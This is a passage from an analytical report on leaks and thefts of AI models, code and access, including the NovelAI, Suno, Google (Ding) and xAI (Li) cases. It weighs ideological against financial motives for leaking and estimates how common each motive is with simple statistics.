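There is also no sign that the intruder objected to Anlatan making a closed product from a public model and other people's pictures, as a believer in open AI might have. The launch drew so many users that it overloaded NovelAI's servers, and such publicity attracts people who simply want the model or want to be known for getting it.

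Free distribution also doesn't rule out a financial motive. 404 Media's *Hackers threaten to submit artists data to AI models* reports that a group called LunaLock broke into Artists&Clients, a website where people commission art, and threatened to publish the site's source code and its users' personal data unless the owners paid. If a victim refuses to pay and the intruders publish the files, outsiders may see only free files from an anonymous source, just as they would if a believer in openness had posted them. Nobody has reported that Anlatan received a ransom demand, but companies don't always disclose them, and the intruder's motive is unknown.

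Much more is known about what the people who shared the files wanted. novelai.dev, a Chinese-language user guide, kept a log that October. On 11 October it gave a software setting that would make people's pictures close to those from NovelAI's official service. On 19 October it warned that links to the models were going dead and asked readers with spare capacity to set up backups. Another entry passed on a report that "a certain du", presumably the Chinese internet company Baidu, seemed to be blocking NovelAI's model.

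These people clearly wanted to use the model and keep it available, which they could want without having a view on who should own AI. Some did have a moral argument. When someone on Hugging Face complained months later about infringement of Anlatan's rights, another user asked whether NovelAI's use of artists' work wasn't piracy too. Elwes made a similar argument about OpenAI, but this user was mocking a complaint about files that were already public. As with LLaMA, the sharers' enthusiasm explains why the files spread but not why someone first took them.

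### Anlatan's attempts to remove the files

On 12 November, five weeks after the breach, Anlatan sent Google two takedown notices about notebooks on Colab, a Google service for running programs on its computers through a web browser. Anlatan wrote that people were using the notebooks to distribute leaked checkpoint files, which are saved copies of a model's weights. In one notice, Anlatan wrote that Google's form would not accept a Colab address, and both notices listed an address on Google Drive, its file storage service, instead. In the other notice, Anlatan argued that the notebook's title showed its owner meant to distribute the leaked models.

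An anonymous user copied the text of both notices from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, into *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face discussion in which the user alleged that another image model infringed copyright. The notices are probably authentic, because the user gave their Lumen reference numbers and the notices' wording closely resembles Anlatan's complaint to GitHub. Others in the discussion called the posts spam.

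That complaint, which Anlatan sent on 30 November, covered one project and 23 copies that other users had made of it. According to Anlatan, the project's front page linked to the leaked software, and its files included part of the company's own server software, "hydra", which the user had copied and pasted. The company said this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its property. Sixteen of the 23 copies still had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original now had "ImageAI", so the user had probably renamed the project, perhaps to make it harder to find.

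By then the files had been available to download for almost eight weeks, and hobbyists had begun to derive other models from them. But the notices may still have protected some of Anlatan's income, because people who needed a ready-made notebook on Google's computers might well pay for convenience if the notebook disappeared. Those who could find a torrent and set up the software were probably never going to subscribe.

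### What Suno's code showed

The Suno breach exposed information about the company rather than a model people could run. Record companies had sued Suno for training on their recordings. Suno had already admitted in court that it used tens of millions of recordings, or "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, but it had not disclosed where it got them.

404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, published on 15 July 2026, drew on source code, apparently from 2023 and 2024, that contained instructions for scraping (automatically collecting material from websites). One file recorded 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music. Comments in another gave the lengths of nine datasets, which add up to about 382,000 hours, though some may overlap. Two datasets whose labels point to YouTube Music account for about 70 per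 cent of that total. Pond5, a stock music library, supplied 62,117 hours, and the streaming service Deezer 12,287.

The source of the songs matters in court. Suno says that training on them is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The record companies also argue that Suno got around YouTube's technical protections to take the songs. They treat this as a separate violation, so Suno could win on fair use and still have to answer that claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* suggested that the code might strengthen the cases brought by Universal and Sony.

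Nialler9's *Suno hack alleges the AI music generator scraped Youtube, Deezer, podcasts* reported Suno's response that it had learned of the breach in November and quickly contained it, and that the exposed code was "outdated and no longer in use". That may be true, but the lawsuits also concern Suno's past conduct. Suno did not dispute in this statement that the code was its own.

### "Anything and everything"

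The hacker, who used the name ellie.191, said they got in using Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through third-party software that programmers install. The worm obtained a Suno employee's credentials, which gave the hacker access to the company's internal code. The hacker's only explanation for choosing Suno was "I like to hack anything and everything."

That is a statement of curiosity, or perhaps pride. It fits the method, because a worm collects credentials wherever it spreads, and the hacker may have picked Suno only after finding that its credentials worked. It doesn't fit a campaign about musicians' rights very well, and someone who broke in to expose Suno would probably have gone to the press before the following July, though reading a large body of code takes time.

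The hacker approached 404 Media with the material, according to MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*. The hacker may have come to think the public should know about the scraping, or may have wanted credit for the hack. Money could also have been a motive. CPO Magazine noted that Suno had not disclosed any ransom demand, but Suno kept the breach quiet for months and might have kept a demand quiet too.

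### The customers' records

The hacker told 404 Media that they had also accessed information on hundreds of thousands of Suno's customers. But Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a database that people use to check whether a breach has exposed their details, lists 55,282,226 accounts. Most of the records were email addresses, or phone numbers for people who had signed up with one. Tens of thousands of payment records contained names, home addresses, purchase amounts and the card's type, expiry date and last four digits.

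Suno said that "no sensitive personal information was compromised", pointing out that it did not hold customers' full card numbers. That is a narrow definition of sensitive, because a home address and a list of purchases could help someone plan a convincing fraud, and even an email address can reveal that a professional songwriter uses Suno. Suno had not told its users about the breach, and some who heard about it from 404 Media were unhappy.

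Teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users* reports that the stolen data had appeared online before 404 Media published its article. The reports don't establish who put it there. If it was the hacker, they were trying to reach other people as well as journalists.

### Opening a model and exposing a firm

Opening up a model requires releasing the whole file, because nobody can run the model without it, but exposing a firm's conduct requires only enough evidence for a competent person to check. In Suno's case, readers could learn how many YouTube clips the firm had collected without receiving the program that collected them, and a journalist could leave out anything that would harm other people.

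Exposure also has to reveal something that isn't already public. NovelAI had already said on Twitter that it trained on Danbooru, so nobody needed to break in to establish that. Suno had not disclosed its sources, and musicians learned something from the breach that they had wanted to know. The record companies could have asked the court to order Suno to hand over its records, but courts can keep such material confidential, and Warner had already dropped its case and signed a partnership with Suno. Musicians who weren't suing could hardly count on learning anything from the lawsuits.

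This is a respectable argument for publishing what the code showed, but the hacker isn't known to have made it. The public can benefit from a break-in that someone committed for fun, and that benefit doesn't make the hacker a protester. It also doesn't make the break-in legal or settle whether it was justified.

Taking customers' data weakens either justification, because neither purpose requires it. NovelAI's model would run just as well without a list of subscribers, and the evidence of Suno's scraping was in its code. The customers had not trained a model on anyone's work or kept one closed. A few customer records did help show that Suno had concealed the intrusion from its users, but a few dozen would have been enough, and the hacker was the one who had broken in.

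An intruder in a hurry might copy everything and sort it out later, which could explain why they took the records, but not why they kept them for months or let others have them. An intruder who cared only about the scraping could have deleted the records once they had copied the code.

The damage also spreads quickly once files are public. In 2021 somebody posted the source code of Twitch, Amazon's video streaming service, to 4chan, saying they were "giving it away FOR FREE". Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch* reported that the files also contained records of what Twitch had paid its streamers. Almost immediately, someone turned the leaked data into a searchable database.

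The hacker's treatment of Suno's customers doesn't make the evidence about Suno less reliable. A record company or a musician can still use an accurate account of where the songs came from. But the customers can fairly object that the hacker had no need to take their home addresses, since 404 Media's readers learned about the scraping without seeing any.

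## How ideological insiders differ from insiders who steal for money

The Suno hacker needed an employee's stolen credentials to reach the company's code. An employee already has access and usually knows which files matter. Mercenary insiders use that access and knowledge to get money, a job or a company of their own, while an ideological insider would use them to release a model to the public or embarrass the firm.

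Court papers document insiders who steal for money far better than ideological ones. The fullest records concern Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, and Xuechen Li, an engineer whom Elon Musk's company xAI sued in 2025. The best evidence about ideologues comes from people who had approved access but did not work for the firm, such as the artists who gave the public access to Sora. Any account of how an employee with the same beliefs would act is therefore partly inference.

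### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips run AI work efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him access to designs that most of his colleagues could not see. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded them to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

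In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered Ding the post of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for training large AI models. He told Google about neither the offer nor the company. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' allegation that an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, to make it look as if Ding was in the office.

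Google noticed further uploads that Ding made on 2 December 2023. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, without mentioning the earlier files. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. At the end of the month Google learned that he had presented himself to investors there as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched its network records and found the older uploads, the first of which he had made about nineteen months earlier. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January, the day before his flight.

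The jury found that Ding stole secrets about Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not take a model's weights. Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven such counts and seven of economic espionage, and raised the number of files they said he had taken from more than 500 to more than 1,000, according to the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*.

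His lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes one lawyer telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him for the remaining convictions, seven trade-secret counts that each carried up to ten years. Ding got a total of a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to repay about $189,000. He was also fined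 $25,000 according to Mint, or $2,500 according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the department's claim that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan money for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The indictment describes a signed agreement for a seven per cent stake, but this doesn't establish that anyone paid.

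### xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers. He helped train Grok, the company's AI model, and worked with components from all of the company's technology. In the summer of 2025 xAI helped him sell about $7 million of his shares, and he received the last of the money on 25 July.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled, renaming and compressing them first, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a statement that he had returned the company's property and deleted any copies, which xAI calls false, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025).

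xAI also claims that Li admitted taking the files and trying to hide it, once in a handwritten document and again in meetings, with his lawyer present each time. If the document is as xAI describes it, it is strong evidence. But a complaint contains only one side's account, and Li did not respond to the Standard's request for comment.

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) says Li was accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base". At a hearing on 2 September 2025, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. The judge, Rita Lin, signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that day. It required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for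 up to two weeks, and barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its material was deleted. The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it. A judge can grant such an order on early evidence, so this one did not settle whether Li had stolen anything.

xAI separately sued OpenAI, and in June 2026 Lin dismissed that case. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets. Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, reported that the dismissal was with prejudice, which means that xAI cannot bring the same claims again. The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and left open what Li himself had done.

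### From access to life afterwards

Both kinds of insider can start with legitimate access, but they need to take different things. Someone stealing for money needs whatever a particular employer or investor would value, which may be a chip design or a few lines describing a training method. Someone who wants the public to run a model needs all of its weights. Two thousand pages of PDFs might come to a few dozen megabytes and take a second to send. A one-terabyte model would take about 76 minutes at the speed Presser got when he downloaded LLaMA, and most connections are slower. A firm therefore has a better chance of noticing an ideological insider while they are copying. It loses this advantage if the insider shares an access key instead, because a key is only a line of text.

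A new job often prompts insiders who steal for money. Li had a start date at OpenAI. The timing is less clear in Ding's case. According to the indictment, his first upload came shortly before Rongshu's emails about a job. Reuters describes the company as already courting him when the thefts began, while Mint places the offer several months later. His main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, so a firm that checked only the final month of each leaver's activity would have missed them.

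An ideologue is more likely to act because of something the firm does, such as closing a model it had promised to publish or treating people badly. They may therefore still be an insider when they leak, and leave as a result. Elwes and the other Sora artists had not announced they were quitting the programme when they gave the public access to Sora, and OpenAI shut them out within three hours.

Both kinds of insider have to hide their preparations, but for different lengths of time. An ideologue must avoid notice until the upload finishes. After that, the release has to be public, even if the person stays anonymous, because a release nobody hears about neither gives people access to the model nor embarrasses the firm. An insider who steals for money has to keep the victim from finding out for as long as the stolen material is useful. Ding disguised the files, lied about the uploads and concealed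 two companies. Such extensive concealment creates more evidence. Google's security system compared where employees logged in with where their badges were scanned, so having someone else scan Ding's badge could have raised the alarm it was meant to prevent. Security footage eventually showed another person using the badge.

An insider who steals for money also needs an audience, but one that will pay and won't tell the victim. Ding had to persuade investors that he could build something valuable, and a document he circulated at Zhisuan mentioned Google's computing platform and added "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Wire China quotes Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, as saying that Ding advertised Google's software in China and went on "a marketing spree". Google found out about Zhisuan either because somebody told it or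 because it came across the conference some other way.

The two kinds of insider also expect different lives afterwards. Ding and, if xAI is right, Li were planning careers in the same industry, and those plans depended on nobody finding out. The Sora artists expected OpenAI to stop working with them and said so. An employee who published weights under their own name would probably lose their job and face a lawsuit, but might gain admirers and could explain the decision in public. An employee who leaked them anonymously for ideological reasons could still lose their career years later if any colleague recognised the file's origin.

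These differences suggest where an investigator might find evidence, though an individual case can depart from the pattern.

| Stage | Theft for gain | Release from belief or in protest |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | Job offers, a second employer, investor meetings | Objections to managers, public arguments, talks with other critics |
| During copying | Small, selected transfers, perhaps over months | One very large transfer, or a sudden jump in the use of a key |
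| First sign for the firm | A rival's pitch or product, or a check on a leaver's laptop | A public post |
| After release or departure | Payments, travel, deleted logs, false statements about returned files | The file itself, any recipient mark, the account that posted it, a statement |
| Hardest to establish | What the new owner has done with the material | Who an anonymous leaker is, and the reason |

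Deleted logs don't distinguish insiders who steal for money from ideological ones, since an ideologue who wants to stay anonymous will delete them too. A payment or an undisclosed company is better evidence of a financial motive, but it still calls for caution, because many engineers look for other jobs and very few of them steal when they leave.

### When money and principle mix

Intelligence officers traditionally use the mnemonic MICE, for money, ideology, coercion and ego, to remember why people betray an organisation. Nevo lists bribery, extortion and appeals to ideology as ways to turn an employee, which covers the first three. Ego applies to people who want to feel important or to prove that an employer underrated them. MICE is a useful reminder to look for more than one motive, but it has no separate category for grievance, which can contribute to any of the others except perhaps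 coercion.

Ding's motives were probably mixed. He stood to gain a salary from Rongshu and then a company of his own, and the title of chief executive may have appealed to him after years as one of Google's many engineers. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, saying that he planned to help China reach international standards in computing power. That could have been patriotism, but applicants also tend to tell funders what they want to hear.

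Chhabria's rulings are a good example of how to handle this kind of evidence. He asked what Ding intended when Ding took the secrets, between May 2022 and April 2023. The application to the talent programme came later, in late 2023. The judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan during the earlier period, according to the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). He also found no evidence at trial of government ties among the people Ding worked with in China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

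Many people who claim to have leaked from principle would struggle to pass the same test. An engineer might copy a model in March to sell it, fail to find a buyer in June, and publish it in September with a manifesto. The ideological reasons for publishing it may be sincere, but the engineer took it for money. An investigator would need messages or drafts from March to know that. Someone could also copy a model to publish it, lose their nerve, and later find that a competitor would pay for it.

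Li's motive is harder to judge than xAI's complaint suggests. xAI emphasised that he had millions in cash on the day of the alleged copying, but having just received $7 million, he needed money less than most people do. He may have wanted an advantage in his next job, or a record of his own work, which is the excuse Ding gave Google. Neither motive would entitle him to xAI's files. If the allegations are true, his new job would still place him among the mercenary insiders, but Lin's later ruling is a reason not to assume that the new employer had asked for anything.

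A grievance can also be about money when the insider has no prospect of payment. The Sora artists complained largely about unpaid work but earned nothing by opening up the tool. It helps to ask whether money was the subject of the complaint or the reward for the release, though it can be both, as when an underpaid engineer sells a model to get even.

### Whether believers are harder to deter

People often assume that threats of punishment work badly on someone who acts from conviction. A good argument for this rests on what happens to the benefit once the firm finds out, and it doesn't require believers to be braver than thieves.

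Suppose an insider values success at G and the punishment at L, and has a probability p of being caught afterwards. When a firm catches a thief, the thief usually loses the benefit too, because the new employer withdraws the job or the start-up collapses. The thief's expected gain is therefore

(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive only if p is below G/(G + L). When a firm catches a believer who has published a file, the file stays public. If the believer puts the same value G on that, the expected gain is

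G − pL,

which is positive whenever p is below G/L.

If the punishment is as bad as the benefit is good, a thief should stop once the chance of capture exceeds 50 per cent, but a believer should go ahead unless capture is certain. If the punishment is twice as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent for the thief and 50 per cent for the believer. If the believer cares more about the release than about the punishment, even certain capture won't deter them, and someone who publishes under their own name has already accepted that they will be caught.

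What happened to Ding fits the pattern for insiders who steal for money fairly well. According to the memorandum his lawyers filed before sentencing, Zhisuan is defunct, he will never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and he may have to leave the United States. They asked for three months of home confinement and argued that the publicity would be enough to deter others. Chhabria thought deterrence required prison. The lawyers' argument would be even weaker for an ideological insider, because publicity is part of what a protester wants.

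The calculation leaves out several things. A thief may enjoy some of the benefit before the firm finds out, as Ding did for months. Few people know the odds or weigh them this carefully. If the firm stops the copying before anything leaves, neither kind of insider gets anything, so the difference applies only to punishment after a theft or leak.

Trade-secret law may also be easier to use against insiders who steal for money than against ideological leakers. The law under which the jury convicted Ding requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Prosecutors could argue that a free copy of an expensive model benefits everyone who downloads it, and a leaker could reply that nobody was meant to profit. That reply might fail, but Ding could not have made it. The issue matters less when a firm sues for breach of contract, since the agreement Li signed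 with xAI forbade him to disclose or publish its confidential information, whoever benefited.

Ideological insiders may be easier to dissuade than those who steal for money, because a firm can discuss their objections with them. Ding could not realistically have told Google that he was thinking of starting a competitor with its chip designs. People with a principled objection often raise it before they act. Elwes told OpenAI early on that taking part would have to mean engaging critically with Sora. Leahy gave up his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2 after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, not because of threats. But no contract bound him, so his case is weaker evidence about employees.

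A promise to publish later might also satisfy someone who only wants the model to be open eventually. But the leaked SDXL files from Stability AI were probably version 0.9, which the company was about to follow with an open release. If so, the promise of that release didn't prevent the leak. Neither miqudev nor llamanon is known to have warned anyone before leaking, so Mistral and Meta apparently had no chance to dissuade them.

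So the common claim is probably right about punishment but too pessimistic about persuasion. It is uncertain how well either works on employees of the leading AI firms, because the people in these examples were mostly outside those firms, and they had less to lose than someone with a large salary and unsold shares.

### Critics who release nothing

A nervous manager may see employees who raise concerns about a firm as potential leakers. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he warned executives that Grok lacked adequate safeguards, including against giving out information about weapons of mass destruction, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing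 Claims*. He alleges that the company dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his findings.

These are his allegations, and those reports do not describe a court testing them. By his own account, Kim argued inside the company and then went to court, and he did not give the public a model. Publishing Grok's weights would have worked against his purpose, because anyone could then have removed whatever safeguards it had. An employee who hands documents to a regulator or a journalist goes further than Kim and may break a confidentiality agreement, but still does not release anything that people can run. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures of this kind.

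An employee's belief that AI should be open is very poor evidence that they will leak a model, even though people who leak for that reason hold the belief almost by definition. Suppose a firm has 2,000 employees, 600 of them think its models should be open, and one of those 600 is going to leak a model for that reason. A randomly chosen employee has a one in 2,000 chance of being the leaker, and a randomly chosen employee who favours openness has a one in 600 chance. If the firm suspected all 600, it would be wrong about 599 of them.

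If a share s of the staff hold an opinion, learning that somebody holds it can multiply the probability of guilt by at most 1/s. The opinion therefore has to be rare to be informative, and support for open AI is not rare at AI firms. Google and OpenAI both signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, so a manager at either who treated this opinion as grounds for suspicion would suspect people who agree with the company's public position.

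Treating employees as suspects because they defend openness also makes the problem worse. If employees learn that the security team watches people who voice this view, those who intend to leak will keep quiet, and so will those who might have been talked out of it. The firm would lose the early warning that makes ideological insiders easier to deal with than insiders who steal for money.

American prosecutors have seen what can go wrong when an investigation starts from a type of person rather than from conduct. The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, which rights groups criticised and the Biden administration ended in 2022. Ding, by contrast, was convicted on evidence of his conduct. He had uploaded files he had no right to keep, signed a false statement about them and pitched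 a company based on them. Google could have established each of those facts without knowing his views.

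## How common the open-access motive is

At least seven leaks of AI models, code or access became public between 2022 and 2026, and the leakers gave an ideological reason in only one of them. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate of how common the motive is. The true share is probably lower than one in seven, because people who publish a model want others to notice, which makes their leaks more likely to become public than thefts for profit.

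### Seven public leaks

Any count depends on what goes into it. The table includes a case only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happened between January 2022 and November 2026.
2. Someone knowingly gave a model, source code or access to people the firm had not approved.
3. Those people could not have bought or lawfully downloaded the same thing.
4. The firm's response or an outside check indicates that the material was genuine.
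5. Nobody had already leaked the same material.

| Date | What got out | Route | Stated motive | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | NovelAI's code and weights | Outside break-in | None known | None |
| March 2023 | LLaMA's weights | Gated release to researchers | None known | Inference |
| Probably mid-2023 | SDXL's weights, probably version 0.9 | Unknown, perhaps an approved researcher | None known | None |
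| January 2024 | Mistral's "miqu" weights, quantised | Employee of an early-access customer | None from the leaker | Firm's account ("over-enthusiastic") |
| November 2024 | Access to Sora | Testers' key | Protest over unpaid work and OpenAI's control of testers | Leakers' words |
| November 2025, public in July 2026 | Suno's code and customer records | Employee's stolen credentials | Liking to hack "anything and everything" | Leaker's words |
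| April 2026 | Access to Claude Mythos Preview | A vendor's systems | Playing with new models | Unnamed source's account |

The Mythos case belongs in the table only if the person linked to Anthropic's vendor knowingly let the others in, and it is unclear from the published reports whether that happened.

The count excludes accidents because they have no motive to record. Anthropic, for example, exposed 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*. The count also excludes Ding and Li, because neither is known to have released anything to the public, and GPT4Free and the sale of stolen accounts, because they involved services that anyone could buy. Including those services would make the ideological share depend mainly on how many criminal resellers someone had counted.

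Other leaks may meet the conditions too, since there is no complete register of leaks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents, but it is a poor substitute. Its entries, such as *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach*, classify an event by industry, type of harm and severity, but not by motive. Counting entries would also give the wrong number of leaks, because one entry can cover unrelated events. The entry on Claude Code, for example, also covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had extracted Claude's capabilities through large networks of accounts.

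### Strict and loose counts

If only motives that the leakers stated themselves are counted, Sora is the only ideological leak of the seven, and the artists behind it were mainly protesting. No leaker in the seven cases said they leaked a model because AI should be open.

Counting loosely, LLaMA and miqu bring the total to three. In the LLaMA case, many people inferred that llamanon believed in openness, and in the miqu case, the enthusiasm that Mensch attributed to his customer's employee could have been for open AI. NovelAI and SDXL don't qualify even on a loose count, because the only hint of such a motive is that somebody gave the files away.

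Both counts treat an unknown motive as non-ideological. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company's yearly study of security breaches, instead treats unknown values as unmeasured and leaves them out of the sample. Under that rule, only Sora, Suno and Mythos remain, and one of the three cases is ideological.

With so few cases, chance could easily have produced a different result. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval for small counts. It gives the range of true shares that could plausibly have produced the observed one, assuming that the cases are a random sample. If x of n cases are ideological and p = x/n, the ends of the interval are

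(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| What counts as ideological | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated belief in openness | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% to 35% |
| A stated belief in openness or protest | 1 of 7 | 14% | 3% to 51% |
| The same, plus LLaMA and miqu | 3 of 7 | 43% | 16% to 75% |
| A stated belief or protest, leaving out unknown motives | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |

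The strict count is thus compatible with ideology motivating hardly any leaks or half of them. A single discovery could also change it a good deal. If llamanon came forward with messages from early 2023 that explained the leak as an attempt to promote open AI, the strict share would double to 29 per cent.

Verizon does not analyse samples of fewer than five and gives no percentages for samples of fewer than 30. By that standard, nobody should quote a percentage for AI leaks. A researcher would need about 96 cases to estimate a share near one half to within ten percentage points. At the rate of seven cases in five years, collecting that many would take nearly seventy years.

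### Leading models that leaked for good

RAND's 2024 count was narrower because it covered only irreversible leaks of leading models, of which RAND counted at least one, arguably two. RAND did not say whether LLaMA or miqu was the doubtful case. It was probably miqu, because Nevo, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, called LLaMA a frontier model "or close to frontier" but said miqu was not Mistral's most capable.

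None of the later cases in the table adds to RAND's count. Sora and Mythos were leading models, but nobody is known to have obtained their weights. The Suno hacker took code and customer records, and the reports do not mention a working model. The publicly known total in November 2026 is therefore still one, arguably two. The leaker did not publicly give a reason in either case, so there is no confirmed example of anyone permanently releasing a leading model because they believed in openness.

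That counts against the idea that idealists regularly give away the best AI. But it doesn't show that leading models are safe from theft, because a competent spy who copied one wouldn't tell anyone.

### Why public cases exaggerate the motive

Suppose there are 1,000 thefts and leaks of AI models, and 100 of them have ideological motives. All 100 become public, because the leakers want others to have the models. The people behind the other 900 mostly want secrecy, and investigators discover only one in ten of those cases. The public then hears of 190 cases, of which 100, or 53 per cent, are ideological, although the true share is 10 per cent.

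More generally, if s is the true ideological share and d is the fraction of other cases that people discover, the share the public sees is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

The exaggeration grows as the other thieves get better at hiding. If the open-access motive's true share were 10 per cent, it would account for 18 per cent of publicly known cases if half of the other cases came to light, and 92 per cent if only one in a hundred did.

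The formula assumes that every ideological leak becomes public, which is unrealistic. A tester might lend a login to a few friends on principle, or a developer and its customer might settle a leak quietly. If only a fraction v of ideological leaks become public, d in the formula becomes d/v. In the example with 1,000 cases, if half of the ideological leaks also stayed hidden, they would make up 36 per cent of public leaks instead of 53. The motive looks more common than it is whenever ideological leaks are easier to discover than other leaks, as they surely are.

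Nobody knows d for AI firms, but it probably depends on the thief's skill. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers understand amateur attackers well because they see tens of thousands of examples a year, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the most capable ones. Even Ding, who was not a professional spy, went undetected for about nineteen months.

The table of seven leaks is also biased because its conditions exclude quiet theft, which any estimate of the ideological share of all thefts and leaks has to include. Ding's is one known case of quiet theft, and Li's is another if xAI's allegations are true. If one quiet theft in ten comes to light, those two represent about twenty, which brings the total to about 27 with the seven public leaks. Between one and three of those 27 cases are ideological, or 4 to 11 per cent. If half of all quiet thefts come to light, the total is 11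 cases and the ideological share is 9 to 27 per cent.

These figures are rough. Courts may have dealt with other thefts that belong in the calculation, and two discoveries could easily come from far fewer or far more than twenty thefts. The Discord group kept its use of Mythos secret until it contacted a reporter, so there may be similar groups that outsiders don't know about. Each such group would lower the ideological share further, unless its members had ideological motives, which the Discord group never mentioned.

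### What breach reports count

Researchers have much more data on security breaches in general. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using records from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. It defines a breach as the confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. Among breaches with a known motive, 88 per cent were motivated by money and 13 per cent by espionage, with some counted under both because a breach can have several motives, according to a security company's summary, Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

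The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts a much wider range of events. ENISA (2026) studied incidents that affected EU countries and organisations in 2025, whether or not anyone obtained data. Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) gives the total as 8,257. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives figures by industry, and the information sector, which includes software publishers, is probably the closest to AI.

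| What the figures cover | Money | Espionage | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 1,099 breaches in the information sector | 84% | 16% | 2% |
| Verizon, 2,281 breaches through simple attacks on web applications | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| Verizon, 766 breaches in which insiders misused their access | 33% | 4% | Not listed |
| ENISA, all recorded incidents in the EU | 29.3% | 5.9% | 57.3% |

ENISA's figure for ideology is nearly thirty times Verizon's figure for the information sector, mainly because ENISA includes DDoS attacks, which made up 51.3 per cent of its incidents. In a DDoS attack, people flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, usually without obtaining any data. The previous edition, summarised in ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, attributed almost 80 per cent of incidents to ideology, all of them DDoS attacks by activists.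 Either edition's figure for ideology would be badly wrong as an estimate of the share of leaks with an ideological motive.

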